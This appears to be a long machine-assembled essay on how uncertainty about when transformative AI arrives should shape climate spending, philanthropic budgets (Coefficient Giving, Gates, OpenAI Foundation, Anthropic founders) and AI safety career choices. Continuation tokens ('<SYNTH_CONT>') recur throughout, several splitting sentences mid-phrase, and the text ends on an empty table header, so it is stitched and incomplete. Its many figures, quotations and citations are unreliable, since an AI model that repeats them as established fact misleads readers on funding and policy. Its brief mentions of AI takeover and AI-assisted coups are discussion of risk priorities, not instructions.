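AI might instead make it cheap to take carbon dioxide out of the air. According to the Global Carbon Project, methods other than planting trees now remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of annual fossil emissions. Removing a decade's 400 billion tonnes over twenty years would take roughly 9,000 times as much removal each year. The IPCC also sees limited evidence that removing 1,000 billion tonnes would lower temperatures by the same 0.45°C that emitting them adds, and people would have lived with the extra heat until the carbon was removed.

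### What each mistake would cost

If AI arrives early and makes carbon harmless, some of the money governments spend on cutting emissions now will have been wasted. Comparing that waste with the harm from waiting requires two prices.

The social cost of carbon is the total harm, in today's money, that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide does. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimate it at $185 in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*. Mirova's summary of the paper gives their 90 percent range as $44 to $413.

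Euronews (2022) reports the IPCC's finding that measures costing $100 or less per tonne of emissions avoided could cut emissions to half their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of those cuts would cost under $20 a tonne. It is now too late to make all of these cuts by 2030, but the prices are still a useful guide.

Suppose the world could avoid 10 billion tonnes of emissions a year for ten years, at an average of $50 a tonne. That would cost $5 trillion and prevent $18.5 trillion of harm. The table shows the regret for each choice, ignoring the timing of the costs.

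| Choice | AI early, and carbon becomes harmless | AI late |
|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions now | $5 trillion | None |
| Wait for AI | None | $13.5 trillion |

Cutting emissions now has the higher expected value if the chance that transformative AI arrives late is above 27 percent (5 ÷ 18.5). The earlier estimates of that chance ran from 17 to 48 percent, so most of the range favours cutting. Minimax regret, which does not use probabilities, would put about 73 percent of the money into cutting emissions.

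This table gives the chance of a late arrival above which an emissions cut is worth making. That threshold changes a lot with the two prices.

| Cost of the cut, per tonne | If a tonne does $44 of harm | $185 | $413 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 45% | 11% | 5% |
| $50 | Never worth it | 27% | 12% |
| $100 | Never worth it | 54% | 24% |

If each tonne emitted does $185 of harm, cuts costing $20 a tonne are worth making throughout the 17 to 48 percent range for the chance that AI arrives late, but cuts costing $100 a tonne are not worth making even at 48 percent. A planner who doubts that AI will arrive late should therefore drop the most expensive measures first. Hattiangadi and colleagues go too far in calling the expectation of early AGI baseless, given METR's findings at Anthropic. Their climate argument works even if they are wrong about that, because the $20 cuts are worthwhile even if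 the chance of a late arrival is only 11 percent.

Several other assumptions could reverse the answer for a $50 cut. The $185 includes harm far into the future. If AI arrived in 2060 and people then removed the carbon dioxide from the air, they would prevent some of that harm. Preventing half of the total would raise the threshold from 27 to 54 percent. Other models also give lower figures. In the version of DICE that Ye and colleagues use, a tonne emitted in 2025 causes $84 of harm under today's weak policies, which implies a threshold of 60 percent.

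The $185 also includes harm to everyone in the world. A country that suffers 5 percent of that harm would count only about $9, so it would reject even the $20 cut if it considered only its own interests. The calculation therefore suits a philanthropist, or governments acting together, better than a single finance ministry.

Other assumptions favour cutting emissions. In the table of regrets, an avoided tonne is worth nothing once AI arrives, but even cheap carbon removal would cost something. If removal cost $30 a tonne, every tonne already avoided would save $30. The threshold for a $50 cut would then fall to about 13 percent, without counting any harm done before the removal.

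To reduce the harm from warming, AI may have to reduce the share of income that people lose, not just make them richer. Jacobin compares Huang's view to the early climate models of the economist William Nordhaus, which gave little weight to future damage partly because future people would be richer. But if warming destroys a fixed share of income, richer people lose more dollars, even though each dollar matters less to them. If, as assumed earlier for the pension saver, a given percentage loss matters equally to rich and poor, these two effects cancel.

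### If AI raises emissions first

AI could also make each tonne of avoided emissions more valuable by speeding up economic growth. Ye and colleagues added AI to the climate-economy model DICE in two versions. In the modest one, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers and networks did. In the other, its effect resembles that of the Industrial Revolution, and income per person grows by 4.1 percent a year in 2100 instead of 1.8 percent. Both versions account for AI's power use, the emissions AI helps avoid, and better protection against climate damage, for example through weather forecasts.

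| If climate policy stays weak | No AI boost | Modest AI | AI like the Industrial Revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | None | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Harm from a tonne emitted in 2050 | $166 | $126 | $425 |

With modest AI, better protection against climate damage outweighs the extra emissions, so an avoided tonne of emissions in 2050 is worth about three-quarters as much as it would be without AI. In the more dramatic AI scenario, it is worth about 2.6 times as much as without AI, so retained value (r) is well above 1.

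However, in the model AI prevents about 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2035 without the kind of breakthrough Wright and Amodei hope for, such as fusion. Ye and colleagues calculate that in the dramatic version, AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output by about 90 percent to cancel the emissions it causes. They consider that unlikely, but an AI that did decades of energy research in a few years might achieve it. Their results are therefore best read as a warning about AI that makes people rich without transforming the energy supply.

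Whether AI transforms the energy supply depends partly on who pays. Cheap fusion power would find buyers without government support, at least where new plants were needed, but nobody profits from removing carbon unless a government pays for it. Jacobin argues that technology may not change politics fast enough to prevent a catastrophe. Clatterbuck and her co-author found the same weakness in the hope that AI will cure malaria, and it applies more strongly to carbon removal than to clean power.

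People who expect large economic gains from AI also have a self-interested reason to want a carbon tax. In the dramatic scenario, climate costs cancel about a quarter of those gains if climate policy stays weak, but only about 1 percent with the best possible tax. The tax also justifies more investment in AI, because returns are higher when there is less climate damage.

### Which climate spending depends on the date

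Climate budgets pay for very different things, and some of them would be useful whenever AI arrived. The table's ratings are rough judgements.

| Spending | If AI arrives early | If AI arrives late | Dependence on late arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts that pay for themselves | Saves money from the start | The same | Hardly any |
| Cuts at $20 a tonne | May save the cost of removal | Worth about nine times its cost | Low |
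| Cuts at $100 a tonne | Mostly wasted if removal is cheap | Worth almost twice its cost | High |
| Grids and transmission | Supplies data centres, connects new power plants | Connects wind and solar farms | Low |
| Adaptation, such as flood walls | Protects people in the meantime | Protects more people for longer | Low to moderate |
| Basic energy research | AI may soon overtake it | Could supply the missing technology | High |

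*Lots of low- and no-cost ways to halt global warming* (2022) quotes the IPCC as finding that the market benefits of some options for cutting emissions exceed their costs, so a government can fund those options without taking a view on AI.

Adaptation would keep much of its value even if AI ended new emissions, because the world would stay about as warm as it was by then unless someone also removed carbon from the air. Ye and colleagues estimate that AI could eventually reduce the damage at 3°C of warming from 3.12 to 1.81 percent of output, but more than half of the damage would remain. Still, a government can't rely on adaptation alone. *Power Couple?* (2026) describes the usual view that cheaper adaptation makes cutting emissions less worthwhile, along with the warning that without cuts, warming could exceed people's ability to adapt.

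Basic research is the work most at risk of being made redundant, since AI may soon do much of it better. As with gene-drive research, small grants are easier to justify than large ones. A funder could concentrate on what AI-led research would also need, such as test reactors and people who know how to run them.

Subsidies for building clean technology can lower costs in a way that research alone can't, because manufacturers learn by producing. Between 2010 and 2019, the costs of solar power and lithium-ion batteries each fell by 85 percent, and the cost of wind power fell by 55 percent. The IPCC credits these declines to public research, pilot projects and subsidies that created demand. Costs fell much less for large, complex technologies with fewer chances to learn. Fusion would probably be one of these, so even if AI designed a working plant by 2030, its electricity might stay expensive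 for years.

Electricity grids are the safest large investment. A transmission line can take ten years or more to plan and build, and it is useful whether the electricity comes from wind farms or fusion. AI companies already need more power and would need far more if transformative AI arrived early.

Private investors already pay for much of the power supply that AI needs. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar companies have signed deals to supply data centres for Google, Meta and others. Venture capital for climate technology reached $26 billion in the first half of 2026, up 55 percent on last year, but investment in carbon management and low-carbon fuels fell sharply. Public and charitable money may therefore do more good in those two fields, though its value there depends more on AI arriving late.

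The deals haven't stopped emissions from rising at Microsoft, Google and Meta. Hattiangadi and colleagues expect fossil fuels to meet most of AI's extra demand, because low-carbon projects are slow to arrive. Relying on fossil fuels would be a poor choice if the AI boom then faded, because a gas plant built for a data centre could supply other customers and keep emitting for decades, while a solar farm could replace someone else's fossil power.

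The Irish Times' *AI arrives at Cop31 as both climate ally and climate problem* (2026) reports on a pledge at November's United Nations climate summit for countries to support AI but make sure its power is sustainable. A government could sign the pledge whatever it believed about when transformative AI will arrive. Keeping it would mean building transmission lines quickly enough that data centres don't have to run on gas.

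## How large philanthropic funders divide their money

Charitable funders can act on a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive more easily than governments can, because they don't have to persuade voters first. Four are especially relevant here. Coefficient Giving advises several rich donors, the Gates Foundation plans to close by 2045, the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and staff have promised much of their new wealth to charity. None of the four publishes a budget divided by arrival date, so an outsider has to infer their expectations from what they fund and how fast they spend.

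### Budgets and stated reasons

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, says the most about timing. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least 50% more than in 2024. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But Berger warns that AI spending might not grow dramatically in 2026, because his staff have limited time and he would rather create organisations that can use much more money in 2027 and 2028. This choice implies that he isn't sure transformative AI will arrive in 2027.

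The biggest increase in 2026 went to global health. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it calls a one-off surge. Coefficient says that Berger and Otis Reid, who runs the health and wellbeing programmes, have different AI timelines. They didn't need to agree on a date, because their main reason for the increase was that they expect other donors to give much more later.

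A few weeks earlier, Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, acknowledged that the vast majority of the funder's work on health, science and growth isn't focused on transformative AI. The call offers $10 million to $30 million for work that is, or 1 to 3 percent of the GiveWell commitment.

The Gates Foundation, which is much larger, plans to spend $9 billion a year, and a further $200 billion in all before it closes (Gates Foundation, 2026). About 70 percent of the 2026 budget is for global health, according to NonProfit PRO's *Gates Foundation Sets Historic $9B Budget Ahead of 2045 Wind-Down*. The foundation explains in *The road to 2045* that it is closing because it believes the problems it set out to tackle can be solved within two decades. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reports that the foundation has no plans to change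 its strategy drastically.

Spending a steady $9 billion a year is slow for anyone who expects transformative AI to arrive early. With the invented arrival dates from the first worked example, the foundation would on average spend only 51 percent of its money before AI arrived. Doubling its annual spending and closing in 2035 would raise that to 70 percent, but the foundation would also have to accept less promising grants.

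The OpenAI Foundation has been slower still. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. The foundation only received the stake in a restructuring that autumn, so the comparison is a little unfair. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the next year. TMTPost, a Chinese business news site, reports that by December the foundation had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

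$1 billion is only 0.6 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion in assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year, which here would be over $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. It has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and "AI resilience", meaning protection against the technology's risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would spend this money. At $1 billion a year, spending it all would take until about 2051.

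Little of Anthropic's money has been donated so far. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price in November's public offering. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the offering's $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a scheme that matches employees' donations by up to three to one.

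The founders' pledge isn't binding, and Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026) reports that they haven't said when or where the money will go. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. If Dario Amodei's 2030 forecast is right, he and his co-founders have about three years to give money away in a world that still looks like this one. They haven't published any reasons for waiting, though they may have good ones.

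| Funder | Latest spending | Money behind it | Spending period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2025 | Several donors' fortunes | Surge in 2026–27 |
| Gates Foundation | $9 billion budget for 2026 | $200 billion | Closes by end of 2045 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion approved in eight months | $167 billion at end of 2025 | No date announced |
| Anthropic's founders | No schedule announced | $112 billion at offer price | No date announced |

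### A rough split by time to payoff

One way to estimate how these funders divide their money is to sort the programmes with published amounts by when most of their benefits come. In the table, a programme is quick if most of its benefits come within ten years and long-horizon if they take longer. A third group contains work on AI's risks and effects, which matters most around the time transformative AI arrives.

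| Programme | Amount | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, global health, 2026 | $6.3 billion | Half quick, half long-horizon (a guess) |
| Coefficient, GiveWell's recommendations, 2026 | $1 billion | Quick |
| Coefficient, technical AI safety, 2025 | $157 million | AI |
| Coefficient and partners, Strep A vaccine | $140 million | Long-horizon |
| OpenAI Foundation, health datasets | $125 million | Long-horizon |
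| OpenAI Foundation, American community groups | $50 million | Quick |
| Coefficient, preparing health work for AI | $20 million (midpoint) | AI |

On these figures, 54 percent of the money is quick, 44 percent is long-horizon and 2 percent is for AI. The first two numbers depend almost entirely on the guess about how to split the Gates Foundation's health budget, which pays for existing vaccines and for developing new ones. If a quarter of that budget is long-horizon, the overall long-horizon share falls to 24 percent, and if three-quarters is, it rises to 64 percent.

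The table also understates the AI share because it omits Coefficient's other AI grants and the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. But even if those brought the AI total to $1 billion, the share would still be only about 12 percent. Although these funders talk a good deal about transformative AI, most of their money goes to things that would be worth funding without it.

Only some programmes with distant benefits are bets on late AI, and the Strep A fund comes close to being one. The bacterium kills more than 600,000 people a year, according to Coefficient Giving. A new vaccine usually takes over a decade to reach patients, and AI might find a better one first.

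By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's datasets will be worth more once AI is more capable, giving them a retained value above 1, if progress against disease requires both better models and more data. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) expect that it will. In *Public Data for Health*, they point out that AI has made discoveries in parts of mathematics, where nobody needs new observations to check a result. One grant will pay for open data on how the body absorbs small molecules, to help predict which drugs will fail.

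### Separate pots for separate worldviews

Coefficient's spread of causes is partly deliberate. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, set out the policy of "worldview diversification" in 2016. A worldview is a set of moral and factual beliefs that favours one kind of giving. Someone who thinks a hen's suffering matters nearly as much as a person's will want to fund very different work from someone who thinks only people matter, or that the far future matters most. Under the policy, a funder allocates a substantial amount of money to each worldview it finds plausible, rather than everything to the most likely one.

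Large funders divide their money among causes partly because of diminishing returns, as with the invented foundation earlier. Another reason is that it is hard to put a meaningful probability on a moral view, or to compare a hen's welfare with a child's life. Dividing the money also keeps experts working in several fields in case the funder changes its mind. And people with different outlooks might agree to such a split in advance if they didn't know which of them would control the money.

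Critics have found a problem with fixed pots. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued in 2023 that a funder who gives each cause a set amount every year will miss trades that would leave every worldview better off. For example, suppose the last $1 million in each pot would achieve the following:

| Year | Health pot | Animal pot |
|---|---|---|
| First | 250 lives saved | 1 million hens helped |
| Second | 150 lives saved | 2 million hens helped |

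If a funder lends $1 million from its animal pot to its health pot in the first year and returns it in the second, it saves 100 more lives and helps a million more hens. Funders can make such trades by allowing loans between pots, but they need staff who can spot the opportunities. Even with these loans, nobody has a principled way to decide how big each pot should be.

Coefficient now follows the policy only loosely. Berger's letter describes moving money within each cause area, and sometimes between them, until the last dollar spent on each option does equal good, though some budget decisions between worldviews remain zero-sum. He also thinks GiveWell's safe, well-tested programmes provide modestly useful diversification, because Coefficient's other health grants go to riskier research and policy work. Reid disagrees, and thinks ordinary cost-benefit analysis already covers this.

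The arrival date of transformative AI is a factual question, and this autumn's evidence moved many forecasts within weeks, whereas no experiment can settle how much a hen's welfare matters. If funders set up fixed pots for early and late AI, they could not shift money between them in response to such evidence. The hybrid rule described earlier suits the arrival date better because funders can adjust its limits on the probability. A small fixed pot for late AI might still help protect research groups that would break up if their funder followed every change in the forecasts.

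### Spending now or investing to give later

A funder also has to decide how to divide its money between years. The economist Philip Trammell has made the best-known case for "patient philanthropy", which means investing now and giving much later. His argument starts from the reasons people earn interest at all. In the standard formula,

Interest rate = impatience + η × growth rate

where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 2 percent a year, growth is 3 percent and η is 1, so the interest rate is 5 percent. A charitable fund then grows by 5 percent a year. The good each dollar does falls by about 3 percent a year, because the people it helps are getting richer. The fund's power to do good therefore grows by about 2 percent a year, which is 22 percent after ten years and 170 percent after fifty. A funder who cares equally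 about people in every year collects the reward that markets pay for other people's impatience.

The argument for waiting fails if the money has more than about a 2 percent chance each year of being lost, seized or diverted. AI adds to that risk. If money becomes useless once AI arrives, the 3.8 percent yearly risk used earlier to adjust GiveWell's discount rate is enough to make waiting a mistake.

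But later money might also be far more abundant. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, suggests that if transformative AI arrives within ten years, shares exposed to AI could be worth ten times as much or more. Suppose there is an even chance of this. Call the growth in the fund M, and the good that each later dollar does, compared with a dollar today, v. Then

Value of waiting ten years = 0.5 × 1.22 + 0.5 × M × v

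Giving now is worth 1, so waiting is better if M × v is above 0.78. The last column uses 0.3 instead of 1.22, on the assumption that a fund invested only in AI shares does badly if transformative AI arrives late.

| If AI arrives within ten years | Ordinary fund if AI is late | AI shares that slump if AI is late |
|---|---|---|
| Later money is useless | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Fund doubles, each dollar does a quarter as much good | 0.86 | Not applicable |
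| Fund grows tenfold, each dollar does a twentieth as much | Not applicable | 0.40 |
| Fund grows tenfold, each dollar does a quarter as much | Not applicable | 1.40 |

Waiting is worthwhile only in the last row, where the fund grows enormously and there are still many good things to fund. This could be true of research, since MacAskill notes that once AI can do a job, an organisation can hire as much AI labour as it can afford. It is less likely to be true of malaria nets, because fewer people would need donors to buy them in a much richer world.

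Anthropic's founders could have a sound reason to hold their shares if they mean to fund research after AI arrives, but it would be a poor reason if they mean to fund global health. Either way, the value of their pledge can change a lot while they wait. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge about 30 percent below November's offer price.

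### The argument over moving money towards AI

Effective altruists, whose donors include several of the people above, have argued for two years about how much AI should change their giving. Some want to leave AI to specialists and return to global health and animal welfare. Others think the movement is finished now that AI safety has its own institutions.

MacAskill, a founder of the movement, rejects both. He wants it to keep its older causes but also take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including neglected problems such as the welfare of AI systems, AI-assisted coups and mass persuasion. He suggests that perhaps 15 percent of people in the movement should work mainly on the new areas for now, rising to 30 percent or more. He concedes that these areas can't yet absorb much money because they have few organisations.

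He doesn't want a complete switch to AI, partly because it might come late. Like Lifland and Kokotajlo, he thinks the wait could be long if AI hasn't arrived by the time investment growth slows. He says the movement should be robust to that, and he plans to focus on AI himself for about five years. This is a sensible way to limit the bet, provided the older work can survive a five-year break.

Another argument is that every cause, even those unrelated to AI safety, should plan on the assumption that transformative AI is likely. An education charity, for example, would ask what schools need if AI tutors soon become excellent. That is good advice as long as the charity doesn't treat transformative AI as certain. A similar argument applies to animal advocacy. If persuading people to give up meat is nearly hopeless without transformative AI, advocates might reasonably concentrate on scenarios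 where it arrives. This depends on those scenarios being easier to influence, but an AI that reflects the values of most people today might give very little weight to the welfare of chickens.

The dispute became most intense over Coefficient's $1 billion for GiveWell. Dalva argued on an effective altruism forum that the decision was a mistake, because donations to AI, biosecurity, American democracy or new farming technology would probably do far more good over ten years than donations to global health. A ten-year return is less impressive if transformative AI might arrive in year three, although this matters less for AI safety work, which has to succeed before then. The stronger reply is that GiveWell can pass a billion dollars to existing programmes, while staff time limits Coefficient's AI grants, so cutting the health grant wouldn't automatically have produced more good AI grants.

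Some people also worry that enthusiasm for AI has taken money from other catastrophic risks. Nuclear policy has lost funding, but the MacArthur Foundation, one of its largest private supporters, decided to leave the field in 2021, before most of the present AI wealth existed. At Coefficient, nearly every fund has a bigger budget in 2026, so its non-AI funds may have shrunk only as a share of the total. This is hard to check because, according to a reply to Dalva, Coefficient now lists only selected grants.

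Cutting biosecurity funding would make little sense whether transformative AI arrives early or late. Coefficient's biosecurity plan includes protective masks, safer buildings and systems that detect unfamiliar germs, all of which would help against an AI-designed pandemic in 2029 or a natural one in 2050.

### How other funders change the best split

Coefficient Giving's decision to spend faster shows why a funder has to consider other funders' spending when choosing its own split. Coefficient argues in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that funders together do the most good if total spending is fairly even over time. Those who can spend now should therefore go first and leave later years to donors whose wealth is still tied up in shares.

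Suppose a funder has $2 billion to spend over two periods, and the good done in each period rises with the square root of total spending in that period. If there are no other donors, the funder should spend $1 billion in each. If other donors are certain to add $3 billion in the second period, it should spend everything in the first. If there is only an even chance that they will, it should spend about $1.3 billion in the first period and keep $0.7 billion in case they don't.

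Coefficient accepts that the money may not come, but thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than it expects as to be low or zero. It would rather spend now and correct course later than wait. It also expects early spending to help organisations grow, an effect the example leaves out. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that GiveWell's research team has grown from 38 to 79 people in two years. GiveWell gave $418 million in 2025 and may exceed $1 billion in 2026. If the new donors never appear, some of that capacity will be unneeded.

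The same reasoning decides how much Coefficient sends to GiveWell. Coefficient now accepts health grants that cost up to $100 for each year of healthy life, twice its previous limit. A grant at that limit scores about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, where higher numbers mean more good per dollar. GiveWell has lowered its minimum from 8 to 6, so its weakest grants still do about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient's weakest. Moving money from Coefficient's weakest grants to GiveWell does more good until the two funders' weakest grants are equally effective.

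When foundations hedge over when AI will arrive, other funders' spending can completely change what each one should do. The hypothetical foundation from the section on disputed probabilities wanted 26 percent of all money in long-horizon work if early and late AI were equally likely. Suppose it controls a tenth of the total. With the same beliefs about AI, it should put nothing into long-horizon work if other funders already put half of their money there, but everything it has if they put in nothing.

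This works only when funders support similar things, since the Gates Foundation's vaccines don't make up for a missing pension reform. Funders can also leave gaps if each expects another to pay. They would have to tell each other what they plan to fund. The two with the most AI wealth have announced the least about their plans.

Most of the large funders' wealth is in AI shares, which could lose much of their value if AI is late. The OpenAI Foundation's stake, the Anthropic founders' pledge and the planned public benefit fund come to about $354 billion, compared with the Gates Foundation's $200 billion. If a long delay cut the value of AI shares by 80 percent, the $354 billion would fall to $71 billion, and the Gates Foundation would hold 74 percent of the combined money, up from 36 percent. Large-scale philanthropy might then depend mostly on the Gates Foundation, which plans to close in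 2045. Donors whose money is not in AI shares therefore have a good reason to keep some of it for the years after 2045.

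## How the AI safety field divides its effort

People who work on AI safety make the same choice with their careers that funders make with their money. A researcher could spend 2027 testing the models that companies are about to release, or setting up a research group that will do its best work in 2040. Nobody seems to have counted how many people do each, so Ord's suspicion that the field is betting on early arrival is a guess, and he concedes in his Forethought essay that the full portfolio is hard to know.

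How likely each date is settles only half of the question. The other half is leverage, the good that a given effort does if that date turns out to be the true one. Multiplying the two shows how heavily each date should count in a decision:

Weight of a date = (probability × leverage) / (sum of probability × leverage over all dates)

Suppose transformative AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early, and a year's work does three times as much good in that case as it would if AI arrived late. The early date scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the late one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the early date gets 43 percent of the weight. If the work did four times as much good, the two dates would count equally. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about what to work on if they estimate this multiplier differently.

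### The case for early dates

In a comment on Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the best-known case for focusing on early arrival. He agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. Rob Wiblin read the comment to Ord in July 2026 on a podcast from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (*Where AGI timelines go wrong*).

One of his reasons is neglect. If AI arrives in two years, only people already working on the problem will have had time to help, so each of them counts for more. By 2040 governments and many more researchers will probably have joined in. Early dates are also easier to plan for, because the leading companies, their methods and the politicians in charge will be much the same. Greenblatt adds that people think more concretely about a world they can see.

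He also thinks that early arrival is riskier and that most work does more good in riskier worlds. The second claim is partly right, since nobody can reduce risk by ten percentage points in a world where the risk is only two percent. But it can't hold at every level of risk, because one more researcher would probably make little difference if catastrophe were 99 percent likely.

Finally, Greenblatt expects work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI comes early. Someone who prepares for AI in 2028 still has time to change plans if it arrives later.

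Neglect is the least stable of these reasons because it fades as people act on it. Under the square-root returns used earlier for the hypothetical foundation, quadrupling the number of people working on early arrival would halve what each of them adds, reducing a threefold advantage to 1.5 times.

Ord told Wiblin that he agreed with basically all of this, and that he had perhaps focused too much on the risk that work would arrive too late and too little on leverage. But he thinks the arguments fit some people better than others. Someone who joins a government now might have an even chance of a senior post in AI policy by 2035, and would have plenty of concrete steps to take in the meantime. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing an alternative approach to AI safety, and Ord thinks it would be a mistake to tell him to drop it for something quicker.

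### Growth and crowding

In a January 2026 Forethought research note on leverage, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill make the case for focusing on scenarios in which transformative AI arrives later. If AI takes longer, they argue, the field can train more people, save more money and understand the problem better before the critical period begins.

At the historical growth rates of 10 to 25 percent a year mentioned earlier, a community would be between two and six times as big by 2035 as in 2027. In a sense this is the neglect argument in reverse, because the growth that makes early work valuable also makes each later worker matter less.

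Compounding and crowding needn't cancel out. Suppose a person joins in 2027 and, by recruiting and teaching, adds six researchers' worth of effort by 2035, while the field as a whole also grows sixfold. With square-root returns, each researcher then adds about 41 percent as much as in 2027, so the six together add about 2.4 times as much as the one did in 2027. At the slower growth rate, the gain is about 1.5 times. Somebody who spends those eight years on projects that recruit and teach nobody still adds only one researcher's effort, which is worth about 41 percent of its 2027 value if the field grows sixfold.

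Money may compound in another way. If AI's final acceleration is slower, as predicted in the note for later arrival dates, there could be a long period when AI systems can do research but remain under human control, and funders could use as many of them as they can afford.

### What the future would be worth

Forethought's note also raises something that the debate over leverage had mostly ignored. Preventing AI from seizing control of the world, which the note calls AI takeover, does more good if the future it saves is a good one. Taylor and MacAskill therefore separate two kinds of work:

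Value of preventing takeover = reduction in the risk × value of the future without takeover

Value of improving the future = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

The second kind includes preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup and helping people reason well when AI can produce very persuasive propaganda.

To compare dates, Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities to estimate the chance of a nearly ideal future, assuming no takeover, if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The table lists Taylor's estimate first, then MacAskill's.

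| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group takes nearly all power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They think well and cooperate | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

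According to the note's calculations, the future is worth 29 percent more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027 using Taylor's figures, and 54 percent more using MacAskill's. The note rounds this to 30 to 50 percent.

The note also rates the 2035 future 55 to 90 percent higher than the 2045 one, but the upper figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Correcting this lowers her gap from 93 percent to about 75 percent, and 2035 still ranks highest.

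Taylor estimates that the main risk of extreme power concentration comes from America if automation arrives in 2027, and from China if it arrives in 2045. For 2027, she gives America an 85 percent chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries, and a small group a 22 percent chance of then seizing control there. That makes the American risk about 19 percentage points, compared with 5 from China. For 2045, the American risk falls to about 2 points and the Chinese risk rises to 25. Her case against later dates therefore depends heavily on a guess that a Chinese victory would lead to extreme concentration of power half the time.

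The note says that concentration of power is the main drawback of the early date, but in the first row of the table the 2035 future is only 5 to 8 percent more valuable than the 2027 one, out of a total difference of 29 to 54 percent. Most of the rest comes from the two rows about values and thinking, where MacAskill also counts milder concentrations of power, which may explain the discrepancy. Those rows are also the hardest to estimate, and Taylor calls several of her own numbers "illegible guesses". The authors warn that they could easily have favoured the earliest date if they had made the estimates on another day. The note is more useful as a reminder to include the value of the future at all than as a source of estimates.

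The estimates can still help people choose which date to plan for. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if automation came in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if she could cut the risk by at least about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came then. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet that condition. They doubt that funders do, because new projects can't make good use of tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. They therefore advise funders to aim closer to 2035.

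For work on improving the future, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios where transformative AI arrives around 2045. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if AI arrives late, so an improvement is more likely to make a difference. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60 percent with early arrival and 80 percent with late arrival (invented figures), the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late scenario. However, they aren't sure that improvements will be as easy to make by then. AI safety researchers have close ties with today's leading companies, but would have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese one if one were leading by then.

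Greenblatt finds this the most sympathetic objection to his view. He doubts that so much of the field's work should go into improving the future, and he doubts that such work has more leverage later, but he is very uncertain about both.

### The decision-importance example

*Timelines to what?*, a post by tlevin on Coefficient Giving's Substack, proposes asking when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, instead of treating AI's arrival as a deadline, as arguments about leverage usually do. Some of those decisions may already have been made, and others will come after AI has automated AI research.

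In the spring, Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance to full automation of AI research by about September 2028. When tlevin asked him about important decisions, he put the weight later, endorsing something like 15 percent of the total importance before 2029, 25 percent from 2029 to 2032, 20 percent from 2033 to 2036 and 40 percent after that.

The post then multiplies by leverage, which it sets at 3 before 2029, 1 from 2029 to 2036, and one-third afterwards. The four products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, or 44, 24, 19 and 13 percent of their total. The periods before 2029 and after 2036 therefore swap places, with the earlier one now the most important of the four and the later one the least.

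The leverage figures come from median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. The table shows how the result changes with other figures.

The last column applies each set of weights to tlevin's example of someone considering a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. She would do no useful work until 2029, then 40 percent more each year from 2029 through 2036 than she would without the degree. With no adjustment for leverage, she gives up 15 points and gains 40 percent of 45, or 18.

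| Leverage (before 2029, 2029–2036, later) | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | Later | Net gain from the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
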